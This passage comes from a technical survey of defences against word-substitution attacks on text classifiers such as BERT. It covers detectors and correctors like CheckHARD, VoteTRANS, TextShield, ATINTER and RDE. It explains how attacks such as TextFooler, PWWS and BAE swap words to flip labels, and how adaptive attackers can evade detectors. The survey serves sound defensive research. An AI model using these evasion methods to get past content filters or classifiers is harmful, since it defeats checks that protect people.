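Tramèr uses such a function to build a classifier that never rejects an input and withstands attacks up to half the size, $\varepsilon/2$. Given a possibly altered input $\hat{x}$, the classifier works as follows.

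1. Run $f$ on $\hat{x}$. If $f$ returns a label, output it.
2. If $f$ rejects $\hat{x}$, search all inputs within distance $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for one that $f$ accepts, and output the label of that input.

To see why this works, suppose that an attacker has moved $x$ by at most $\varepsilon/2$ to obtain $\hat{x}$. The search in step 2 must find something, because the original $x$ is within reach and $f$ accepts it. The search may find a different input $x'$ first, but that does no harm. By the triangle inequality,

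$$d(x, x') \le d(x, \hat{x}) + d(\hat{x}, x') \le \frac{\varepsilon}{2} + \frac{\varepsilon}{2} = \varepsilon$$

So $x'$ is still within the range in which $f$ either rejects an input or labels it correctly. Since $f$ accepted $x'$, the label $f$ gives $x'$ is correct. If $f$ is robust on some share of inputs, the new classifier is robust at half the distance on at least that share.

Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many. Tramèr also proves the converse, that a classifier robust at $\varepsilon/2$ can be turned into a detector robust at $\varepsilon$. Both constructions need a search that is usually far too slow for images.

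The theorem can still help check whether a detector's results are believable. Tramèr re-examined 14 published detectors, all for images (handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and the larger photographs of ImageNet). For 12 of them, the reported results implied a slow classifier far more robust than the best known ones. One detector's results on CIFAR-10 implied 75% accuracy against attacks of a size at which the best classifier reached 30%. Tramèr suspects that such detectors are weaker than they looked, rather than unnoticed breakthroughs in classification, mainly because most of the tests used fixed attacks that took no account of the detector.

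Unlimited computing time might make robust classification much easier, in which case the implied classifiers would be less surprising. Tramèr doubts this, since a lack of training data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does. A detector can also pass the check and still have serious flaws, as later attacks showed for the noise-based detector by Roth and colleagues, one of the two that passed.

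### Applying the theorem to changed words

Tramèr's proof works for any distance that obeys the triangle inequality, including the number of changed words. If two texts each differ from a third in at most five positions, they differ from each other in at most ten. A detector that withstood every change of up to ten words would therefore yield a classifier that withstood every change of up to five. Half of an odd number is rounded down, so the proof does not yield a robust classifier from a detector that withstands only a single changed word.

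If this condition is taken literally, though, no detector can meet it on short reviews. "A good film" and "a bad film" differ in one word. A detector robust to any one-word change must accept both as clean texts, labeling the first positive and the second negative. But the second might also be an altered version of the first, so the detector must reject it or label it positive, which contradicts the first requirement. Tramèr points out a similar problem with a detector for handwritten digits, whose designers claimed robustness to changes larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit.

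Word-substitution attacks avoid this problem by allowing only synonyms, but then the proof can no longer rely on a simple count of changed words. For example, "sharp" can replace "smart", and "pointed" can replace "sharp", but "pointed" is not a synonym for "smart". If an attacker changes "smart" to "sharp", the search might try replacing "sharp" with "pointed". The resulting text differs from the original in only one word, but it is not an allowed alteration, so the detector's guarantee would not cover it.

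Counting the steps between synonyms solves this, because "pointed" is then two steps from "smart". The theorem applies again, but the detector must now withstand chains of substitutions that the usual attack programs never generate.

The search is feasible for very short texts. With 20 words and ten synonyms for each, there are 19,200 ways to replace one or two words. Long reviews have too many possible replacements to search. TextFooler changes about 6% of the words on IMDb, or roughly ten in a review of median length, and there are some 85 trillion ways to replace exactly half that number. FGWS can be seen as a drastic shortcut that tries only one nearby text, chosen by word frequency.

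Tramèr's check can also be applied to FGWS. The check adds up a detector's published false positive rate, share of attacks missed and error rate on clean inputs. For FGWS on IMDb under PWWS, the sum is 9.3 + 23.6 + 6.6 = 39.5%, which leaves an accuracy of at least 60.5% if no attack is worse than PWWS. The certified classifier of Jia and colleagues already keeps 75% accuracy on IMDb under any combination of its listed synonyms, so this would not be a breakthrough. The assumption about PWWS is the weak point, because FGWS gave considerably less protection when Wang and colleagues let an attacker target it directly.

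### When the substitution changes the meaning

All these calculations take the original label to be the correct one. Human studies cast doubt on that for a good many adversarial sentences.

In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) asked people to rate, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), whether the changes to a text preserved its meaning. The average was 3.28 for TextFooler and 2.70 for the genetic attack, both well below 4 ("agree"). In one review, TextFooler had changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". Morris and colleagues suspect that earlier studies got better results partly because they asked instead how similar the texts were. Two sentences that differ in one word may look similar even if they mean different things.

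They then made TextFooler stricter, and Yoo and colleagues later used this version in their tests. It requires much closer synonyms and more similar sentences, with limits set from human judgements, and it screens the results with a grammar checker. The table compares the two versions as attacks on BERT.

| Dataset | Meaning preserved (1–5), TextFooler | Meaning preserved, stricter version | Attack success, TextFooler | Attack success, stricter version |
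|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |

Most of TextFooler's successes evidently relied on substitutions that the stricter version forbids. Some of these substitutions may have preserved the meaning, because strict limits also exclude some harmless synonyms. When Morris and colleagues removed only the limit on how far apart a word and its replacement may be, the success rate on IMDb rose back to 87.1%.

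Changing a text's meaning does not always change its correct label. A "sappy motorbike" is nonsense, but a reader may still guess whether the reviewer liked the film. Jin and colleagues found that people gave the original and the altered sentence the same label 92% of the time on MR, although later ratings of how well the meaning was preserved were mediocre. Morris and colleagues give an example of the reverse. If the task is to sort texts into modern and early modern English, replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label.

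Dyrmishi and colleagues asked each participant to label five adversarial reviews mixed with five unrelated originals. Participants later rated, from 1 to 4, how well other altered reviews preserved the original's meaning. The table shows the attacks that are most common in detection research, with a faster version of the genetic attack.

| Attack | Readers gave the original label | Meaning preserved (1–4) |
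|---|---|---|
| BAE | 55.4% | 1.7 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 2.07 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 2.09 |
| Genetic (faster version) | 84.2% | 2.67 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 2.47 |
| All nine attacks | 71.9% | 2.11 |
| Unaltered reviews | 88.8% | – |

For TextFooler and the genetic attack, the difference in reader agreement between altered and unaltered reviews is not statistically significant, so the original label is a reasonable standard. For BAE, readers agree with the original label barely more often than chance. Garg and Ramakrishnan, who introduced BAE, had found much higher agreement, but with far fewer annotators.

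In the previous section, WDR had its largest lead over FGWS on BAE. That lead still matters if the aim is to detect tampering, but a corrector that restored the original label of every BAE review would disagree with these readers almost half the time.

Readers also mislabel ordinary reviews, so not every disagreement means that the sentiment has changed. Assuming readers make mistakes equally often on altered text, a rough calculation shows that the attacks would have had to reverse the sentiment of about 22% of the reviews to produce the 71.9% figure, or make about 44% so unclear that readers had to guess. Both probably happened, since participants also rated adversarial reviews as less clear than originals (2.60 against 3.44 out of 4). Attacks may reverse or obscure the sentiment of longer reviews less often, because more of the text remains to show what the writer thought.

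Adversarial texts written by hand can also change the correct label. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) reports that, according to other readers, only 58% of the human-written examples that fooled the classifier kept their original sentiment.

One FGWS failure listed by Mozes and colleagues shows how this affects the scores. The original sentence reads "the spark of special anime magic here is unmistakable and hard to resist". PWWS changed "magic" to "deception", "hard" to "laborious" and "resist" to "hold", and RoBERTa labelled the result negative. The only word FGWS replaced was "unmistakable", which became "subtle", and the label stayed negative. This counts as an error because the original was positive, but someone who saw only the PWWS version could well call it negative too, because it describes "deception" that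 is "unmistakable".

Whether the altered text still serves the attacker depends on how the text is used. Dyrmishi and colleagues argue that hate speech has little effect on readers who no longer recognise it as hateful, even if it gets past a filter. But if a company only counts positive and negative reviews, a wrong label distorts its figures even if nobody can understand the review.

Sentiment classification is also an easier test, because a text's sentiment seldom depends on a single word. In fact-checking, changing one word can turn a true claim into a false one. At CheckThat! 2024, a competition that included attacks on misinformation classifiers, human judges found that only 11% of one team's adversarial examples preserved the meaning (*OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024*, 2024). Of another team's examples, 7% preserved the meaning, 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense (*Robustness of Misinformation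 Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*, 2025). In one example from the first team, "Teck was a professional athlete" became "Teck was a professional maid". If the original claim was true, a corrector that restored its label would label the claim that Teck was a maid as true.

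## From detection to correction, 2022 to 2026

DISP and FGWS relabelled the texts they repaired, but WDR left its candidate labels unused. Later in 2022, *CHECKHARD* (Nguyen-Son, Ung and colleagues) presented a method that detects adversarial text and also outputs a final label. The method replaces words instead of removing them, and it needs only the victim classifier's label, not its logits or probabilities.

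### Voting on labels after word replacement

In one example, PWWS changes "a warm, funny, engaging film" to "a warm, laughable, charter film", and a CNN labels the result negative. Replacing "charter" with "engage" or "engaging" restores the positive label, but replacing "film" with "show" or "footage" does not. As with WDR, a single change can restore the label because the attack stops as soon as the label flips. PWWS changed only one word in 49.7% of the adversarial sentences it made from SST-2.

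CheckHARD uses this in four steps.

1. Classify the text $X$ and note the label $y$.
2. For each word, make variants of the text that differ from $X$ only in that word. The substitutes come from an existing attack program, such as PWWS.
3. Classify the variants and calculate $R_i$, the share of labels for word $i$ that differ from $y$.
4. If $R_i$ exceeds a threshold for any word, output the most common label among all those collected so far that differ from $y$.

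Relabelling uses a different threshold from the one for alarms. Nguyen-Son and colleagues tune it to find every text the classifier mislabels, including unaltered ones. Other classifiers trained for the same task, called support models, can also label the variants and add their votes.

With two classes, every vote in step 4 is for the same label, so CheckHARD's correction amounts to the flip rule from the previous section. Nguyen-Son and colleagues tested it only on two-class datasets, SST-2 and IMDb. Their results therefore measure how well CheckHARD identifies the texts whose label it should swap, but don't show whether the vote would find the right label among several. The figures below are accuracies in percent under PWWS, with RoBERTa as the support model (XLNet when RoBERTa was the victim).

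| Dataset | Victim | Clean | Clean, CheckHARD | Attacked | Attacked, FGWS | Attacked, CheckHARD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | CNN | 81.9 | 88.3 | 4.5 | 65.5 | 95.6 |
| SST-2 | BERT | 93.3 | 89.2 | 13.6 | 75.5 | 90.5 |
| SST-2 | RoBERTa | 95.3 | 89.0 | 15.0 | 76.7 | 89.1 |
| IMDb | CNN | 86.1 | 90.3 | 0.0 | 71.6 | 97.6 |
| IMDb | BERT | 92.0 | 93.2 | 0.6 | 77.5 | 96.4 |
| IMDb | RoBERTa | 95.1 | 95.3 | 0.5 | 86.8 | 97.0 |

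Much of the improvement comes from the support model, RoBERTa. The attack targeted the CNN, so RoBERTa might have labelled many of the altered sentences correctly by itself, but Nguyen-Son and colleagues do not report that baseline. Without the support model, CheckHARD restored the CNN's accuracy on SST-2 to 82.4%, still 17 points above FGWS, although the two methods' F1 scores for detection were almost equal. The paper does not give this version's accuracy on unaltered text, so the effect of the extra corrections on that accuracy is unknown.

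CheckHARD also took its substitutes from the same program the attacker used. When the substitutes came from nine other attack programs and there was no support model, accuracy under PWWS was between 67.4% and 77.6%. When PWWS attacked the CNN and CheckHARD together, accuracy was 37.0%, though FGWS did worse, at 15.2%.

A year later, Nguyen-Son, Hidano and colleagues (2023) simplified the method in *VoteTRANS*. For each word in the input, VoteTRANS substitutes variants, takes a majority vote of the resulting labels, and raises an alarm if the winning label differs from the input's label or ties with it. This removes the threshold, so the detector needs no training. In their example, PWWS rewrites a news item about "a project to test wireless public transport" to include "tryout radiocommunication", which changes a CNN's label from science to business. When "radio" or "wireless" replaces "radiocommunication",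 the majority label is science.

The winning label is correct in this example, but VoteTRANS returns only "adversarial" or "original". This is a missed opportunity, because the tests included AG News, where a vote could have chosen among the three topics left after ruling out the predicted one. Nguyen-Son and colleagues do not report how often the winning label was correct.

As a detector, VoteTRANS averaged an F1 of 93.0% across the 14 settings that Mosca and colleagues had used for WDR, compared with 85.4% for WDR and 77.5% for FGWS. In these tests it again had a support model and the attacker's own source of substitutes. When it used PWWS substitutes to detect BAE attacks on Rotten Tomatoes, its F1 fell from 79.1% to 65.5%, slightly below WDR's. An attacker who had to fool both the CNN and VoteTRANS succeeded on 0.4% of AG News items and 4.3% of IMDb reviews. Against a corrector, an attacker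 can also succeed by provoking a wrong correction.

The vote can go wrong on short texts. DistilBERT correctly labelled the original sentence "your children will be occupied for 72 minute" negative, but 29 of 39 one-word replacements turned the label positive. After the attack changed the sentence to "your child will be occupied for 72 minutes", only one of 42 replacements changed the new, wrong label. A vote would therefore have given both versions the wrong label. Original texts whose labels change this easily account for 40.7% of the errors that Nguyen-Son and colleagues examined on these reviews. They recommend that people recheck texts with unusual votes.

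The voting also takes a lot of computation. With PWWS substitutes and one support model, VoteTRANS averaged 1,151 predictions per IMDb review, nearly five times as many as WDR would need. Checking only the most influential 5% of the words reduced this to 61 predictions and still gave an F1 of 94.7%.

### TextShield's detector

TextShield, by Shen and colleagues, looks for altered words through saliency, a measure of how strongly each word affects the classifier's output. Their argument starts from an attack that follows the gradient. Let $F_{y_j}(X)$ be the probability of the currently predicted class $y_j$, and let $\mathcal{L}$ be a loss that is low when the classifier outputs the label the attacker wants. The attack moves the vector $w_i$ of each word a step in the direction that lowers the loss. If the loss depends on the text only through $F_{y_j}(X)$, the chain rule splits this step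 into two factors:

$$w_i' = w_i - \eta \, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial F_{y_j}(X)} \cdot \frac{\partial F_{y_j}(X)}{\partial w_i}$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size. The first factor is the same for every word, so how far each word moves depends on the second factor, the word's saliency. Shen and colleagues conclude that saliency should help reveal which words an attack has changed.

The attacks tested don't work this way, since they swap whole words and use no gradients. But PWWS and TextFooler also start with the words that most influence the output, so the argument probably still applies. A larger gap is that the derivation concerns the original sentence and its correct label, while the detector receives the altered sentence and its wrong label. A substitute in an influential position may not be influential itself, though it often will be, because the attacker chose it for its effect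 on the classifier.

TextShield calculates saliency for the predicted class in four ways.

- The vanilla gradient is the derivative of the class's probability with respect to the word's vector, averaged over the vector's components.
- Guided backpropagation keeps only the positive gradients, which indicate support for the prediction.
- Layerwise relevance propagation compares the input with a neutral reference, such as vectors of zeros. Shen and colleagues include it because guided backpropagation can return zero in some cases.
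- Integrated gradients add up the gradient along a straight path from a neutral vector $w_i^0$ to the word's actual vector:

$$R_{ij} = (w_i - w_i^0) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F_{y_j}\big(X,\; w_i^0 + \alpha (w_i - w_i^0)\big)}{\partial w_i} \, d\alpha$$

The absolute value of each measure gives one importance score per word. Four LSTMs, one for each measure, process the scores in the order of the text, whereas WDR sorts its scores and so loses that order. A small network called the combiner merges the LSTMs' outputs and determines whether to raise an alarm.

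The detector reads at most 128 tokens and cuts off the rest, so it would probably never examine the end of most IMDb reviews.

Shen and colleagues trained the detector on 2,000 successful adversarial sentences per class and as many clean ones. In the main tests, they trained it on three attacks and tested it on the fourth. With BERT as the victim model, the detector's F1 ranged from 89.9% to 97.5% across three datasets and four attacks, and averaged about 3 points higher than WDR's.

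That lead may be smaller than it looks. Shen and colleagues write that they took the WDR and FGWS scores from the original papers, but some do not match. For BERT on IMDb under PWWS, they list an F1 of 89.2% for WDR, whereas Mosca and colleagues had reported 92.4%, only 0.3 points below TextShield's 92.7%.

### TextShield's corrector

If the detector raises no alarm, the classifier's label stands. Otherwise, the corrector selects suspect words by their vanilla gradient. Word $i$ is suspect if

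$$R_{ij} > \beta \, (R_{\max} - R_{\min}) + R_{\min}$$

where $R_{\max}$ and $R_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest scores. Shen and colleagues got the best results with $\beta = 0.4$. If the scores in a sentence run from 0.1 to 0.6, the threshold is 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.3. The corrector replaces each suspect word with its most frequent synonym, and the victim classifier labels the new sentence.

Shen and colleagues' appendix contradicts their formula for $\beta$. Under the formula, a value of 1 selects no words and 0 selects every word above the minimum. In the appendix, 0 selects only the most important word and 1 selects every word. Anyone rebuilding TextShield has to guess which rule applies to the value of 0.4.

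TextShield's repair closely resembles FGWS, which also replaces suspect words with frequent synonyms and classifies the result. FGWS ignores common substitutes such as "ancient", but TextShield could select one if it strongly affected the label. However, the words that most affect the label in an ordinary review are often those that express the reviewer's opinion, so the corrector tends to replace them after a false alarm.

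Shen and colleagues kept the same replacement step but tested ways of choosing words other than by saliency. Choosing rare words, as FGWS does, lowered accuracy on attacked texts by 7.3 to 10.6 points. Choosing nouns and verbs, without using the classifier, lowered it by only 5.8 to 7.0 points. Saliency evidently helps, but even a crude rule recovers many labels. This fits Hauser and colleagues' finding that hiding a few random words reverses many attacks.

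### Results on clean and attacked texts

Shen and colleagues used 1,000 clean and 1,000 attacked texts for each combination of classifier, dataset and attack. They added TextShield's corrector to FGWS and WDR because, they said, neither could relabel a text. They also tested SEM, which retrains the classifier to treat synonyms as the same word. The results below are percentages for BERT. The attacked columns are averages over PWWS, TextFooler and two versions of the genetic attack.

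| Defence | IMDb clean | IMDb attacked | AG News clean | AG News attacked | Yahoo clean | Yahoo attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 33.3 | 94.6 | 59.6 | 77.7 | 22.8 |
| FGWS + corrector | 88.7 | 79.3 | 93.5 | 81.1 | 75.8 | 58.4 |
| WDR + corrector | 88.5 | 82.0 | 93.0 | 84.1 | 76.5 | 61.4 |
| SEM | 89.5 | 87.2 | 94.1 | 88.5 | 76.2 | 65.5 |
| TextShield | 88.3 | 88.5 | 94.0 | 89.9 | 76.0 | 68.5 |

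On Yahoo, TextShield's accuracy ranged from 64.5% under TextFooler to 70.5% under one of the genetic attacks. That is a substantial recovery on a task with ten classes, where the flip rule would be of little use. SEM comes within three points of TextShield on every dataset without a detector, but it requires retraining the classifier.

The new corrector probably put FGWS at a disadvantage. In Wang and colleagues' tests, which used a different mix of attacks, FGWS with its own repair step had restored BERT to a higher accuracy on all three datasets. That repair step had also barely affected RoBERTa's accuracy on clean IMDb reviews, whereas FGWS with the new corrector lowered BERT's by 3.6 points.

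Under the genetic attack on IMDb, BERT with TextShield labels 90.5% of the attacked reviews correctly, but only 88.3% of the clean ones. Shen and colleagues call clean accuracy a proper upper bound for accuracy on attacked text. That would be true if the attacked texts were altered copies of the clean texts and the defence treated both alike, but neither condition has to hold.

With 1,000 reviews in each set, chance alone could produce a difference of two points, but the way the reviews were selected is a better explanation. Attack programs usually skip texts that the classifier already mislabels, so the attacked set may contain few reviews that BERT mislabels even without an attack. Such reviews make up 7.7% of the clean set.

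The detector's recall supports this explanation. Without a defence, BERT labelled 40.0% of the attacked reviews correctly, which shows that the set includes failed attacks. If another 7.7% were BERT's own errors, 52.3% would be successful attacks. TextShield's recall for this attack is 92.1%, so even a perfect corrector could raise accuracy only to

$$40.0 + 0.921 \times 52.3 = 88.2\%$$

unless it also fixed BERT's own errors. The reported 90.5% is easier to reach if the attacked set mostly leaves those errors out. CheckHARD's results may have the same cause, since its accuracy on attacked IMDb reviews also exceeds its accuracy on clean ones.

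Against BERT-Attack, TextShield raised accuracy on the three datasets to between 63.0% and 64.5%, from 6.0% to 10.8% without a defence. This time the detector had trained on examples from the same attack. Shen and colleagues also tested detection of altered characters (F1 of about 85%) and rewritten sentences (77% to 81%), but they report no accuracy after correction for these. A synonym lookup is unlikely to repair either kind of change.

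TextShield is fairly fast, taking 80 to 90 milliseconds for the whole procedure, compared with 20 to 30 for a single BERT prediction. The corrector adds little time beyond a second run of BERT because the detector has already calculated the gradients. Unlike CheckHARD and VoteTRANS, TextShield requires access to the inside of the classifier.

### Separating missed attacks from failed repairs

A system that detects and then corrects can fail at either stage. If $r$ is the detector's recall and $c$ is the share of detected attacks for which the corrector restores the right label, then the share of successful attacks that end up with the right label is

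$$r \times c$$

If a detector has 90% recall and the corrector restores the right label for 80% of the attacks it flags, 72% of successful attacks end up with the correct label. Of every 100, the detector misses 10 and the corrector fails on another 18. Raising recall to 100% would still leave 20 wrong labels.

Shen and colleagues do not report $c$, but their other figures allow an estimate. Let $a$ be BERT's accuracy on the attacked texts without a defence and $A$ its accuracy with TextShield. If failed attacks keep their correct labels and every wrong label comes from a successful attack, then

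$$A = a + (1-a) \, r \, c$$

The last column below solves this for $c$, using the recall from the separate detection tests. All figures are percentages.

| Dataset and attack | No defence | TextShield | Wrong labels recovered | Recall | Estimated corrector success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb, PWWS | 40.7 | 88.6 | 81 | 90.8 | 89 |
| IMDb, genetic | 40.0 | 90.5 | 84 | 92.1 | 91 |
| IMDb, TextFooler | 28.0 | 86.5 | 81 | 98.0 | 83 |
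| AG News, PWWS | 68.0 | 90.0 | 69 | 93.4 | 74 |
| AG News, genetic | 58.5 | 90.0 | 76 | 91.4 | 83 |
| AG News, TextFooler | 45.5 | 89.5 | 81 | 96.6 | 84 |

On IMDb, TextFooler is the easiest of the three attacks to detect but the hardest to repair. The detector misses 2% of TextFooler's successful attacks, and the corrector fails on about a sixth of the rest. On AG News, failed repairs outnumber missed attacks for all three attacks. The AG News estimates are probably too low if the set of attacked texts includes some that BERT misclassified without any attack.

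TextShield's 90% accuracy on AG News under PWWS also includes texts that needed no correction. BERT already labelled 68% of the texts correctly because many attacks had failed, so TextShield recovered 22 of the remaining 32 points.

With the same corrector, TextShield's final accuracy against TextFooler on IMDb is five points higher than WDR's, and recall alone does not explain the gap. Shen and colleagues list a recall of 98.0% for TextShield and 96.0% for WDR, which should change the final accuracy by little more than one point. The corrector may work better on the sentences that TextShield's saliency detector flags, or WDR may have caught fewer attacks in this test than in the one from which they quote its recall.

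False alarms add a third kind of error by sending clean texts through the corrector. On clean text, TextShield lowered BERT's accuracy by 4.0 points on IMDb, 0.6 on AG News and 1.7 on Yahoo. If 100 of 10,000 film reviews were successful genetic attacks, TextShield would correct the labels of about 84 of them but mislabel about 396 clean reviews that BERT alone would have labelled correctly. At these rates, it would raise overall accuracy only if successful attacks made up more than about 4.5% of the reviews.

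On AG News, the same calculation gives about 76 labels recovered and 59 spoiled, a small net gain. The loss of 0.6 points corresponds to six of the 1,000 clean texts, so a difference of a few texts could easily turn the net gain into a net loss.

In these figures, the original label counts as correct. Shen and colleagues checked 200 adversarial sentences and found that 93.0% to 96.4% had kept their label, depending on the attack. Dyrmishi and colleagues found much lower shares for nearly the same attacks on short reviews.

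### Rewriting every input

A defender can avoid missed alarms by repairing every text. Gupta, Blum and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite*, do this with ATINTER, a version of the language model T5 that rewrites each input before the victim classifier receives it. They attacked the training texts with TextFooler and taught T5 to turn each altered text back into the original. They also trained it on the intermediate versions from before the label flipped, and on unaltered texts that it should copy.

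Learning to copy mostly protects clean text. With BERT as the victim, ATINTER lowered clean accuracy by no more than 0.5 points on any of four datasets. It raised accuracy under TextFooler from 4.8% to 24.0% on SST-2, from 10.7% to 21.1% on MR and from 18.2% to 73.0% on AG News. On MNLI, where a model decides how two sentences relate, it rose from 1.1% to 16.1%. (Gupta and colleagues count only texts that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack.)

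Gupta and colleagues' results on film reviews are poorer than TextShield's, but their tests made the attacker's task much easier. Shen and colleagues measured how well TextShield repaired a ready-made set of adversarial sentences. Gupta and colleagues let the attack program query the classifier and its defence together, as many times as it needed, until it found a sentence that still fooled the classifier after being rewritten. Test conditions can change results greatly. ADFAR's accuracy under TextFooler on MR was 66.0% in Bao and colleagues' experiments but 17.5% in those of Gupta and colleagues.

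Low accuracy under attack is also common in more recent work. On SST-2, *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025) reports 6.3% accuracy under TextFooler for an undefended classifier and 30.4% for the best defence it tested. That defence changes the model's internal representation of the text and uses no detector.

ATINTER can protect classifiers it was not trained for. A rewriter trained on attacks against BERT raised RoBERTa's accuracy under TextFooler from 5.0% to 25.1%. The same rewriter, trained only on film reviews, raised BERT's accuracy from 18.2% to 30.8% on AG News, but only from 1.1% to 2.8% on MNLI. It hardly helped against BAE on SST-2, where accuracy went from 33.9% to 34.2%. Gupta and colleagues suggest that this is because BAE chooses its substitutes differently from TextFooler.

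Larger rewriters work better. Averaged over five attacks on SST-2, accuracy was 20.4% without a rewriter, only 21.9% with the smallest T5 (60 million parameters), and 45.9% with a 3-billion-parameter T5.

Rewriting may also change what a text says. *ExplainableGuard* (2025) describes a language model that repairs texts and explains each repair. In one example, the model treats "hate" in a review as an adversarial substitution meant to invert the sentiment and changes it to "love". If the reviewer really wrote "hate", the repair reverses their opinion, and the explanation would sound just as convincing as it would for a correct repair.

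Other methods make less visible repairs. According to the survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), an early approach masked words and had a language model fill them in again. A later one, DiffuseDef, leaves the words unchanged and adds noise to the classifier's internal representation of the text, then removes the noise in several steps and combines the results.

### Attacking the sentence again

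Attack programs can also correct adversarial text. *Repairing Adversarial Texts through Perturbation* (2022) applies several attack methods to a suspected text to find a slightly changed version that keeps the meaning and that the classifier labels correctly. It reports repairing about 80% of adversarial texts, and the fastest method takes one second per text on average. *The Best Defense is Attack* (2023) likewise runs an attack on each flagged sentence, so that the malicious substitutions have less influence on the label.

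*Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (Morimoto, Morita and Ono, January 2026) developed this idea for use with any detector. An efficient attack changes an input only enough to flip its label, so the altered input lies just across the boundary from its original class. The method calculates which small change would most reduce the classifier's confidence in its current label. It keeps moving the input in that direction until the label changes, then accepts the new label.

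The method restored the correct label for at least 91% of adversarial images in every combination of three datasets and seven attacks. For spoken commands, the figure was at least 97.9%. None of the tests used text. One comparison included a defence designed for text, Wang and colleagues' randomised substitution and vote, but Morimoto and colleagues converted it into random noise on pixels. They leave language for future work. The method would need changes to work on text, because it moves an input by tiny amounts and there are no intermediate steps between one word and another.

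With more than two classes, the nearest other class may be the wrong one. When a simple one-step attack pushed CIFAR-10 images into the class the network had ranked second, the method restored 95.7% of the labels, but it restored only 12.2% when the attack targeted the class ranked fifth. Attacks that approach the target class in many small steps were much easier to reverse, and the method restored about 85% of the labels even when they targeted the fifth-ranked class.

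Morimoto and colleagues also combined their corrector with a detector. In one test on CIFAR-10, the detector caught 77.5% of the attacks and the corrector restored the right label for about 96% of those, so 74.5% of the attacked images ended up correctly labelled. A more sensitive detector raised that share to 90.4%. But the corrector continues until the label changes, so every false alarm on a correctly labelled image produces a wrong label. With the more sensitive detector, accuracy on clean images fell from 96.4% to 85.7%.

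## Newer detectors and common tests, 2022 to 2026

A corrector that runs only after an alarm depends on the detector that raises it. Until 2022, detectors were hard to compare because each research team generated its own adversarial sentences. Yoo and colleagues then published a shared collection of these sentences and a new detector called RDE.

### A shared set of adversarial sentences

The benchmark covers four attacks: TextFooler, its stricter version, PWWS and BAE. The victim classifiers are a CNN, an LSTM, BERT and RoBERTa. The texts come from IMDb (median length 161 words), Yelp (152), AG News (44) and SST-2 (16). Sharing the results saves other teams a lot of computing, since the stricter TextFooler can take 44 hours to attack 5,000 IMDb reviews.

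Yoo and colleagues define two test scenarios. In Scenario 1, the adversarial and clean texts come from separate samples of the test set, so the tester can choose their ratio. In Scenario 2, both come from the same sample, so an altered review can appear alongside its own original, and the ratio depends on how often the attack succeeds. Both scenarios leave out failed attacks, which appear only in an additional experiment.

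The main experiments use BERT and RoBERTa and cover 30 combinations of dataset, attack and classifier. The researchers left out the stricter version of TextFooler against BERT on SST-2 because it fooled the classifier on only about 80 of 1,700 sentences.

### Perplexity and unlikely features

An altered text often reads oddly, so one simple baseline is its perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts it. For a text of $N$ tokens,

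$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left( -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(w_i \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{i-1}) \right)$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives each token after reading the ones before it. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose between 20 equally likely tokens. The benchmark uses GPT-2 as the language model and treats high perplexity as a sign of an attack.

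RDE, short for robust density estimation, uses the classifier's internal features instead. Just before its output layer, BERT represents the whole text as a vector $z$ of 768 numbers. Yoo and colleagues collect these vectors for 8,000 training texts and fit a Gaussian distribution, the multidimensional bell curve, to each class. For a new text that the classifier assigns to class $k$, they calculate the density

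$$p(z \mid k) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{(2\pi)^P \, |\Sigma_k|}} \exp\left( -\tfrac{1}{2} (z - \mu_k)^\top \Sigma_k^{-1} (z - \mu_k) \right)$$

where $\mu_k$ is the mean of the class, $\Sigma_k$ its covariance matrix and $P$ the number of dimensions. A low density raises an alarm. If an attack has only just pushed a negative review over the boundary, the classifier labels it positive, but its features are still unlike those of most positive reviews.

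Fitting a Gaussian directly to the 768 features is unreliable. Many of the features are redundant, so some eigenvalues of the covariance matrix are as small as $10^{-12}$, and inverting the matrix greatly magnifies small errors. Outliers among the training texts also distort the mean and covariance. RDE therefore first reduces the features to 100 with kernel PCA, which finds the directions, including curved ones, in which the data vary most. It then fits the Gaussian only to the most tightly packed subset of the texts, the one whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant.

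The whole fit takes about 25 seconds and needs no adversarial examples, but it requires training texts and access to the classifier's internals. The table shows AUC in percent for attacks on BERT. The "plain Gaussian" detector omits both of RDE's refinements.

| Detector | IMDb, TextFooler | IMDb, BAE | AG News, TextFooler | AG News, BAE | SST-2, TextFooler | SST-2, BAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
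| Perplexity | 76.9 | 67.3 | 91.0 | 73.0 | 73.1 | 67.0 |
| FGWS | 87.1 | 70.9 | 84.2 | 71.3 | 73.6 | 60.3 |
| Plain Gaussian | 94.5 | 93.7 | 93.5 | 92.8 | 79.8 | 76.8 |
| RDE | 97.7 | 96.9 | 96.9 | 96.9 | 87.7 | 81.0 |

RDE had the highest AUC in 29 of the 30 combinations. Perplexity, like FGWS, detects BAE attacks poorly. The short sentences of SST-2 are difficult for every detector. With false alarms on 10% of the clean sentences, RDE caught only 48.0% of the BAE attacks on SST-2. It caught 54.3% of the PWWS attacks, while FGWS caught 79.9%.

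Yoo and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows how RDE works. This attacker keeps replacing words after the label flips, until the classifier gives the wrong label a probability above 90%. RDE's AUC on IMDb fell by about 3 to 6 points, to between 92.0% and 94.7%. FGWS improved slightly, presumably because the extra substitutions added more rare words. For RoBERTa under PWWS, it overtook RDE by 95.3% to 92.0%. An attacker who avoids one kind of detector may therefore become easier for another kind to catch.

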